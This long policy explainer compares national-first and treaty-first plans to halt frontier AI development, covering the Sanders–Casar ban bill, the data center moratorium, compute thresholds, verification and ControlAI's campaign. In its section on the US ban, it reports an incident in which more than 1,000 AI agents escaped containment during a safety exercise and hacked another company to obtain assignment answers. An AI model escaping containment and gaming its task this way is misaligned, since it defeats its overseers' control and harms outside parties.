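# National-first versus treaty-first plans to halt frontier AI

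## What the order of moves means in a plan to halt AI

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. A halt is a binding stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, either temporary (a pause) or open-ended (a ban). Under all the plans, the halt must eventually hold worldwide, but they differ in how to get there. In a national-first plan, at least one country halts or restricts its own developers before any international agreement exists. In a treaty-first plan, binding limits on development begin only with an agreement between states.

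A halt would mainly stop large training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialized chips that produce a new model. Some plans would also stop research into better training methods, because a better method gets a stronger model out of the same chips. People could keep using existing AI. The main motive is fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A model's behavior emerges from training rather than from goals that developers write line by line, and nobody can yet say with confidence what a system far more capable than people would pursue, or whether people could stop it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance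 of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues think a halt is justified despite its real downsides, which include lost benefits from better AI, the loss of the American lead and some new opportunities for authoritarian government.

### Why the halt has to end up global

The argument for a worldwide halt rests on three claims: a superintelligence that escapes control would endanger people everywhere, wherever it was built; if only the cautious countries stop, others will carry on; and those others can eventually build one too, because the knowledge and hardware exist outside any one country. A partial halt would therefore delay the dangerous system and change who builds it. Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to both kinds of plan. They argue that an American pause would last until the nearest Chinese company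 caught up, and that an American–Chinese deal without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest country did, probably within a couple of years.

The first step matters most, and it depends on what one fears. A purely local victory can satisfy somebody who objects to a data center next door, but not somebody who fears extinction.

A global halt also does not require every country to sign. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly all other states and hold back the rest with export controls and sanctions. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI.

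People inside the AI companies describe the same problem on a smaller scale. More than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition that urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They say no single company can slow down alone under the present competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a July 2026 report on the petition, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop.

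This may not be the right game. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organization behind the Scher draft, describes the incentives a little differently in its *Summary* of the draft. No state gains from building a machine that then goes rogue, but AI short of that point has real benefits, and no state wants to fall behind a rival. A government that fully believed this would be glad to stop if it were sure the other side had stopped too. Stopping first might then provide some of that assurance, whereas if continuing is always the better choice, a country that stops first gives up its position for nothing. Much of the disagreement between national-first and treaty-first plans is about which of these descriptions fits Washington and Beijing.

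### Who is at the frontier

At the end of 2026, American companies lead in frontier AI, Chinese companies follow, and hardly anyone else is close. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best publicly available model on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The best model with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind by that measure.

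The United States leads China by more in hardware than in models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. All other countries together have nearly a fifth, more than China, but they do little frontier training with it. A chart of Epoch AI's database of notable models by the writer Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models.

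This is why most plans treat the United States and China as pivotal. The United States has the leading developers and most of the chips, and China is the nearest follower. An American law alone would still have broad reach, because five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

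Other countries do have one kind of leverage, through the supply of AI chips. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

### Laws, orders and agreements

The instruments a government can use to impose or promise a halt differ in whose consent they need and when they become binding. The table covers the United States, where the choice matters most. It draws on Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide for the US Congress, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for agreements between states.

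| Instrument | Who must consent | When it binds | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Both houses of Congress and the President, or Congress over a veto | On the date the law sets | People and companies under US jurisdiction |
| Executive order | The President alone, within powers that the Constitution or Congress already gives | On signature, or on the date the order sets | Federal agencies, and companies where existing law allows |
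| Non-binding joint statement | The governments that make it | Never, in law | Nobody, though breaking it has a political price |
| Bilateral agreement | Both states; on the American side the President alone, Congress, or two-thirds of the Senate, depending on its form | When both have consented, unless the text provides otherwise | The two states |
| Multilateral treaty | Each state that joins, by its own procedure | When enough states have joined to meet the treaty's own condition | Only the states that have joined |

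Executive action is the fastest route and the easiest to undo. A later President can generally revoke an order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains, and Congress can cancel the effect of one that rests on power Congress delegated. On January 20, 2025, for example, the Trump administration revoked a Biden-era requirement that AI developers submit to a federal review. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a similar but voluntary review, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models.

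Ten days later, the same administration showed that it could act quickly. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter directing it to suspend exports of two models and keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had disabled access to both by June 16, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes this action to the Commerce Department's existing power over exports, not to the June order. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would be an awkward basis for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States. A lasting national halt would almost certainly need a statute.

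The word "treaty" also leaves open which kind of agreement is meant. In American usage, it means an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. But by estimates Mulligan cites, more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which skip that vote. Congress authorizes some of these through ordinary legislation, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the President concludes others alone. No court has held that executive agreements can replace treaties in every case. A halt would be much like arms control, and at least one legal scholar, John Yoo, argues that arms control requires a two-thirds Senate vote.

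Even an agreement in force may not bind AI companies. Some provisions commit the United States to other countries, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Since a halt has to stop private firms, a treaty-first plan will probably need a national law as well. The two camps then disagree more about when to pass that law than about whether to have one.

A treaty among many states adds a delay, because it takes effect only once the number or kind of states specified in its text have joined. If the text sets no such condition, every state that negotiated the treaty must consent first, so any one of them can block it. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets this default rule, in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A halt that took that long would come too late by almost any forecast.

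International law offers two partial remedies for the wait. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, and states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Provisional application is useful to anyone designing a halt, because it lets several countries begin together without waiting for the last parliament to vote. What no treaty can do is create obligations for a country that has not consented. (The United States never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch treat many of these rules as binding custom.)

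### Thresholds and verification

A law or treaty against "more capable AI" needs a limit that inspectors can check. Most proposals cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Their cap is well below the frontier, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI.

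Computing power is only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take less than 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over two years, and would fall below the ban's threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven by itself. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models over time, so regulators must either keep lowering it or restrict research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues propose both, while granting that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

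Verification means checking that another party is keeping to an agreement. For training runs, it starts with the chips, which are expensive and specialized, and which a frontier developer needs by the thousand. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what the chips in known data centers are doing. The narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to track, but existing ones are harder to find. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The Scher draft would require monitoring for any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

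Research is harder to monitor than chips because there is less to count. The proposed checks are interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work. These proposals are based on the assumption that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

A halt is easier to verify when a government starts with its own companies, because it can use its own courts, inspectors and subpoenas from the first day. If two rival governments halt together, each needs the other's permission to inspect companies in the other's country.

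### Three questions for every plan

The first country to halt bears the burden alone for a while and risks leakage, the movement of banned work, staff or hardware to places where the ban does not apply. A country with no frontier developers gives up little by halting, but its halt directly prevents little frontier work.

Interim measures are the restrictions and preparations a plan puts in place before an agreement exists. They range from a register of chips to a complete ban. Two plans can therefore aim at the same final treaty but leave the world in very different states during the years of negotiation, which may be the years that matter most.

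Plans tend to be vaguest about what triggers the next stage, which could be a date, a number of signatures, a dangerous capability that shows up in tests, or an accident. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers might prompt rapid action. These are reasonable guesses about what could change minds, but no government can schedule them.

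Advocates have proposed five main answers to the question of who goes first:

- The United States bans frontier development at home, and seeks an international agreement afterward.
- Many countries pass similar national laws in parallel.
- The United States and China reach an agreement that others then join, which makes the plan bilateral-first.
- A coalition of willing states goes ahead without assuming that either giant takes part (coalition-first), often led by middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete at the AI frontier.
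- Governments first prepare the technical and legal means to slow AI down, and keep them ready for an emergency deal.

Most plans fall somewhere between purely national-first and purely treaty-first. MIRI's draft is an agreement between the United States and China, so it is closer to the treaty end. But in the path MIRI sketches toward that agreement, both countries start tracking chips and research at home well before any binding limit on training. A national ban that lapses unless other countries follow is closer to the treaty end than an unconditional ban would be. Some measures fit either kind of plan. For example, a country can set up a domestic chip register without foreign consent, and a treaty inspector would later ask for the same records.

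## A United States ban before any agreement

In the purest national-first plan, the United States stops its own developers whether or not anyone else does. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed such a law in September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

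### The case for going first

The basic argument for a national ban is that the leading developers are American companies, so Congress can stop all of them with one law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 they would stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its competitors. A law would solve most of this problem by stopping every company in the country at once, so that none would lose anything to its American rivals, which are most of its competition.

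Congress can also pass a ban without any other country's consent, whereas a treaty needs a willing counterpart, who can stall or ask for concessions. The possible delay matters a great deal to people who think the danger is a few years away. Sanders compared the situation to a car racing toward a cliff, where the driver should "hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the gas.

The sponsors also cite accidents at American companies. The public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office. No commitment by China would have prevented it. If the most capable systems are also the most dangerous, the nearest danger is in the United States, where American law can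 address it directly.

A ban would also give the United States more standing to ask other countries to stop. On September 22, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) recounts. Given that position, China would reasonably hear a request to stop as an attempt to lock in the American lead. If the United States had already closed its own frontier programs, it would be asking only for what it had done itself. China would then have one less reason to refuse, though it would still be tempted to take the lead while American development was halted.

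Some people who build these systems agree with the sponsors. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity" and that a ban would be an improvement for the foreseeable future.

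### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released its text on September 23. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems that show early signs of it, and pause other advanced development.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement, defines "superintelligence" in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later text seems to set a slightly higher threshold in the first definition. *Sanders superintelligence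 ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

Both versions set a lower bar than the usual meaning of ASI, because neither requires a system to be substantially better than people. The difference between "match" and "beat" also affects how soon a ban could apply. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. A ban on AI that matches human performance could cover such a model immediately, while a ban on AI that beats people in most domains would leave room for years of argument about which tests count.

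The second definition is harder to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to infer the danger from lesser abilities. The bill therefore also bans "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

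This list may matter more in practice than the ban on superintelligence. The sponsors' press material describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier companies already have. Because the bill also bans possession, those companies would have to alter or remove existing models as well as stop training new ones.

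The sponsors may have something milder in mind. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and under its summary the new regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Perhaps a company could remove a dangerous capability and keep the rest of the model. This probably would not work well, because the skills that make a model good at ordinary programming also make it good at hacking and AI research. Reason considers the list too broad. A supporter of a halt could answer that a ban would come too late if it applied only once superintelligence existed.

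Individuals who violated the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the threat of prosecution for recklessness would probably keep them well below the legal limit.

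### When the pause would end

The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training in their draft treaty. As methods improve, developers would be able to train stronger models below this threshold, as they would with any fixed threshold. The ban on precursor traits would cover some of these models because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation went into it.

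The pause could end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition depends on a foreign government. American companies could resume development before any other country had stopped, and the pause would stay in place even if a Chinese company took the lead in the meantime.

After the pause, the department would license the industry. A company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The ban on superintelligence would remain as a fixed upper limit, so how much of the halt survived would depend on how strictly the department enforced that limit.

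This arrangement gives the executive branch a lot of control over the length of the pause. A President could end it sooner by filling the department quickly and having it issue lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. A fully staffed department is also weak evidence that development is safe or that the rest of the world has stopped too. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) favors a different test. He accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary, until people have much better ideas about regulation and about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

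The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent anyone anywhere from building superintelligence. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the bill requires only an attempt, and neither the ban nor the pause depends on whether it succeeds. A reluctant President could comply by opening talks that went nowhere. The sponsors' summary does not mention what the United States would offer China in return for a halt, or what it would do if China refused. This is the least developed part of the plan, even though the American ban protects people only for a while unless other countries join it.

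### The data center moratorium

Six months earlier, on March 25, Sanders had introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers but would not restrict the models themselves.

Under the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if its peak power exceeds 20 megawatts and it has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. The definition includes equipment such as server racks, so installing newer chips in an old building would plausibly count as an upgrade.

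Work could resume only after Congress had passed further laws, which would have to do all of the following:

- require federal review and approval of AI products before their release
- ensure that workers share in the economic gains, including through policies to prevent job displacement and to spread the companies' wealth
- ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, that they receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them
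- end the moratorium in so many words

This trigger is also domestic, but it is much harder to meet than the one in the September bill. An agency can write rules by itself, whereas here Congress would have to agree on a single package that covers AI safety, preventing job losses from AI, and sharing the industry's wealth. The last two are among the most contested questions in American politics, so the moratorium could easily last for many years for reasons that have little to do with whether AI has become safe.

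The bill would slow AI developers without strictly halting them. They could keep training models in their existing data centers, and better methods would let them get more from the same chips. But most of the world's new AI computing power goes into the United States, so a freeze there would remove most of the expected growth unless companies built elsewhere.

The bill's export controls would make building elsewhere difficult. As soon as the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would also cover resale through third countries and transfers within a country. These controls would limit leakage by stopping American companies from shipping their chips to more permissive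 countries, and would put pressure on foreign lawmakers to pass comparable laws.

The sponsors also hope the export ban would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A country that wanted American chips would have to pass the required laws, and no treaty would be necessary.

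However, the required laws would not halt frontier AI development. A country could review AI products before release, protect its workers and electricity customers, and still train larger models. The standard is also so broad that allies would struggle to meet it. Probably no country would meet it on the first day, including the United States, since the moratorium is meant to make Congress pass such laws. A European government with strict AI safety rules might still fail because of its labor or energy policy, depending on how the Commerce Department interpreted the word "comparable".

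The pressure would also fall mostly on countries that now buy American hardware legally, few of which do much frontier training. Washington already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which makes some of its own and has a large supply of smuggled ones. The controls might well bring allies into line with American rules, but they would have less effect on China, the nearest competitor.

One smaller provision could help a later agreement. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Treaty inspectors would want such a list. But the reports are meant for neighbors and environmental regulators, so the required contents include noise levels and cooling chemicals but not the number of chips or the size of training runs. The reports would also cover energy use, which gives only a rough idea of either.

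### The competitiveness objection

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology-policy think tank, opposed the September bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI already brings tangible benefits, that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative. He concluded that safety work should proceed alongside development. He also argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage, possibly a decisive lead, and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks.

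The strength of this argument depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control is. If the risk is tiny, Castro is right that Americans would permanently give up a valuable technology and China would get it. If the risk is large, it is doubtful that China would gain an advantage, because a Chinese company that built a system nobody could control would endanger China too. The argument is hardest to judge if the risk is moderate, because then both the lost benefits and the danger are real, and it matters a great deal whether an American halt changes what China does.

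A United States ban would stop the most advanced developers for at least as long as the developers behind them needed to catch up, and other governments could use that time. The claim that a ban would do nothing about the risks therefore goes too far, but supporters of a halt accept the weaker claim that an American ban alone would not be enough. There is no evidence in ITIF's statement that Beijing would carry on regardless, or in the sponsors' press releases that it would follow.

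Other critics share much of the sponsors' fear but object to a ban that comes before an international agreement. Marcus supports a federal AI agency and can see arguments for a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. Earlier in September, he had urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

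Casar acknowledged at the unveiling that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulating AI companies by law, but it does not deal with China. Food and drug regulators can ignore what foreign companies sell abroad because a bad drug sold there does not endanger Americans, but by the sponsors' own account, a foreign superintelligence would endanger them.

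Sanders addressed China more directly, saying that Washington and Beijing would eventually have to work together to keep the most dangerous kinds of AI from being built. He pointed to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, during Xi's visit to Washington that week. But the Reagan example fits a bilateral-first plan better than Sanders's own bill, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their missiles together. The treaty shows that rivals can make a deal, but not that one of them should disarm before the talks.

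The March bill has a similar problem, because the statements of two people it cites are better evidence for an agreement than for the United States halting first. Its findings name Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among industry leaders who have called for regulation or reasonable pauses. But Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused, and Amodei favored trying to slow down if other countries did the same.

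Probably the best reply to ITIF, which the sponsors make only in part, is that a ban combined with tight export controls would slow China down. Chinese developers would have fewer American chips to buy or smuggle and no new American models to learn from. They would still advance, but they would have to work out new methods themselves. The case for going first depends heavily on whether this would slow them by months or by years.

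### Prospects in 2027

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The September bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not moved since, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again asked for a pause and a ban. No vote followed, and the speech had no legal effect because only the President can formally declare a national emergency.

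Sanders's case in the speech was precautionary. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he conceded the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". He also compared AI to toys and restaurant food, which the authorities investigate or shut down when they hurt people. Precaution supports a worldwide halt more clearly than a national one. If the Americans stop and a less careful developer elsewhere finishes the work, the United States will have given up its own development without protecting itself from the harm.

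Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so they will decide which bills get a vote. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. He is also due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, although his bill went to a different committee. The main obstacle is still Trump, who has dismissed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and can veto any ban. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and therefore many Republican votes. A treaty-first plan would also need Trump's support, which weakens the claim that negotiating with Beijing first would be more realistic for now.

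Public opinion gives the sponsors some hope. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed AI data centers in their area. In November, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Much of the opposition to data centers is probably about electricity bills, water and noise, and people who object on those grounds may not want a national halt. Still, the opposition crosses party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, have both campaigned against them.

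Casar, meanwhile, suggested a smaller measure in November. He called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, until people have the situation under better control. He thought it might attract Republican votes. The day before he first posted the idea, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the speed-up. Some people in the industry share the worry, including Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

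A ban of this sort would be a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress without halting it. Human researchers could still design and train stronger models, only more slowly. The ban would cost less than the September bill and leave American companies better able to compete, but the law would be difficult to write. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The bill's closest provision bans systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and according to Reason, that provision would already make today's frontier models illegal. A narrower law would have to distinguish a researcher who uses AI to write code from an AI that does the research, and companies have already moved a long way from the first toward the second.

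It would also be harder than a training cap to extend to other countries. An American regulator could demand a company's records and question its staff to find out how much of the research its models were doing. A foreign inspector who could only count chips and measure electricity would struggle to tell whether people or machines had designed the experiments running in a data center.

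## National laws passed in parallel by many countries

An American ban needs the President's consent, and a treaty needs several willing governments at once. Some campaigners would rather have every country legislate as soon as it can, and build a treaty on the resulting laws. The nonprofit ControlAI has done the most to develop this approach. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it proposes that countries adopt its measures at home first, and then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty.

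The approach is national-first, but any country can go first. Campaigners can lobby many parliaments at once, so one refusal does not stop them. If several countries copy the same model law, treaty negotiators will start with thresholds and definitions that those countries already use.

### A Narrow Path

The approach goes back to *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan ControlAI published in October 2024. Phase 0 aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would create international institutions to keep competition between countries from undoing the restrictions. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and then build powerful AI that stays under human control.

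Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, explained the 20-year figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. It is partly meant to make planners ask whether all the measures together would hold for that long, not just whether each would help a little. It is also his rough guess at how long governments need to build new institutions and scientists need to lay the foundations. The plan assumes that superintelligence could otherwise arrive within 3 to 15 years.

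Phase 0 consists of six policies. Five of them are national laws, which any parliament could pass alone:

- a ban on developing superintelligence
- a ban on AI systems that can break out of the environment in which their developers run them
- a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems
- a rule that developers must justify a system's safety before they deploy it
- a licensing system for powerful models, with limits on how generally capable they may become

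National regulators, independent of politicians, would enforce these laws. The sixth policy is a treaty that commits countries to the same red lines. *A Narrow Path* is not purely national-first, because it puts work on the treaty in the same phase as the national laws. The five laws do not legally depend on the treaty, and one country can stop its own developers for 20 years. But the goal of stopping everyone for 20 years requires either a treaty or matching laws in every country that could build the technology.

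In Phase 1, an International AI Safety Commission would monitor stocks of AI chips and check that each member enforces its own licensing rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do the riskiest research under tight security and share the results with member states once it had proved them safe. Access to these results would be the main reward for joining.

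### The laws ControlAI asks for

The Direct Institutional Plan turns Phase 0 into a campaign that any citizen or organization can join. Its supporters ask lawmakers, officials and journalists to back four national measures. A country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, require companies to show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and license advanced AI development.

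ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a template brief for any country, proposes a licensing system. Developers would need a training license for any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Data centers and cloud companies with capacity above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application license, which the regulator would grant automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

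Under the first two thresholds, a data center too small to need a compute license would take years to train a model large enough to need a training license, which gives inspectors time to notice. At 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100 chips, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or a little over three years. A developer could split the run among many small sites, but Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that this is inefficient with current methods because the chips have to exchange data quickly.

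Under ControlAI's brief, a company could train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more if the regulator licensed it, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause all training at that scale. The brief's prohibitions are stricter than its licensing rules. Its ban on superintelligence covers any system that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks", a lower bar than the usual meaning of ASI. A regulator could also forbid a system to use outside networks even if its developer allows it, which could rule out many of today's AI agents.

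The strictest measure is probably the requirement that developers show in advance what a system will not do. As an example of an acceptable argument, Miotti suggests a developer could guarantee that a model was trained on no chemistry and so cannot help anyone make chemical weapons. A maker of specialized AI might manage that, but nobody can give such a guarantee for a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet. A regulator who applied the requirement literally would therefore halt frontier development without a separate ban.

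Most countries would not have to create the regulator from scratch. Several already have AI safety institutes, which so far only advise. The British edition of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes giving the UK's AI Security Institute statutory powers, a change the British government had already promised. Few existing laws do the same job. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, but according to ControlAI's *How to Help*, nothing in it would meaningfully prevent the development of superintelligence.

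### The campaign among lawmakers

ControlAI tried its approach in Britain first. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties, over a third of those briefed, publicly supported the campaign. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the number had passed 110, about half of those briefed, by the spring of 2026. They also credit the campaign with prompting two House of Lords debates and helping to submit an amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI. In Canada, a single employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and Parliament held several hearings on the risks of AI.

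This is a lot for a team of fewer than 15 people, and it suggests that many politicians had never heard the argument. But the British supporters signed a statement much weaker than the four measures. In it, they warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they do not ask for a ban. Most of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses at Westminster have not signed, and none of the results ControlAI lists is a law.

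Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. These estimates are weak evidence, because they come from a fundraising appeal and, as the group says, are based mostly on gut feeling. The campaign's next goal in Britain is to get the government to discuss bills and other actions through which the country could champion an international ban. On this view, a national law is valuable mainly because a government that has passed one is more likely to press others for a treaty. That makes the plan similar to a coalition-first one, and Miotti has also co-written a draft agreement for middle powers.

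### Miotti's case for an American ban

Any country can go first in principle, but some matter far more than others. In the June essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and adopt a national policy of preventing its development everywhere. The United States would then work with other countries on an agreement. Each member would prevent superintelligence from being built on its own territory, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build it. Unlike Sanders and Casar, Miotti does not ask for a general pause.

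He thinks such an agreement is enforceable because the supply chain for AI chips is very narrow and large data centers are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data center in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. These images can show a building and perhaps its power supply, but not what the chips inside are computing, so they are more useful for finding sites than for checking them.

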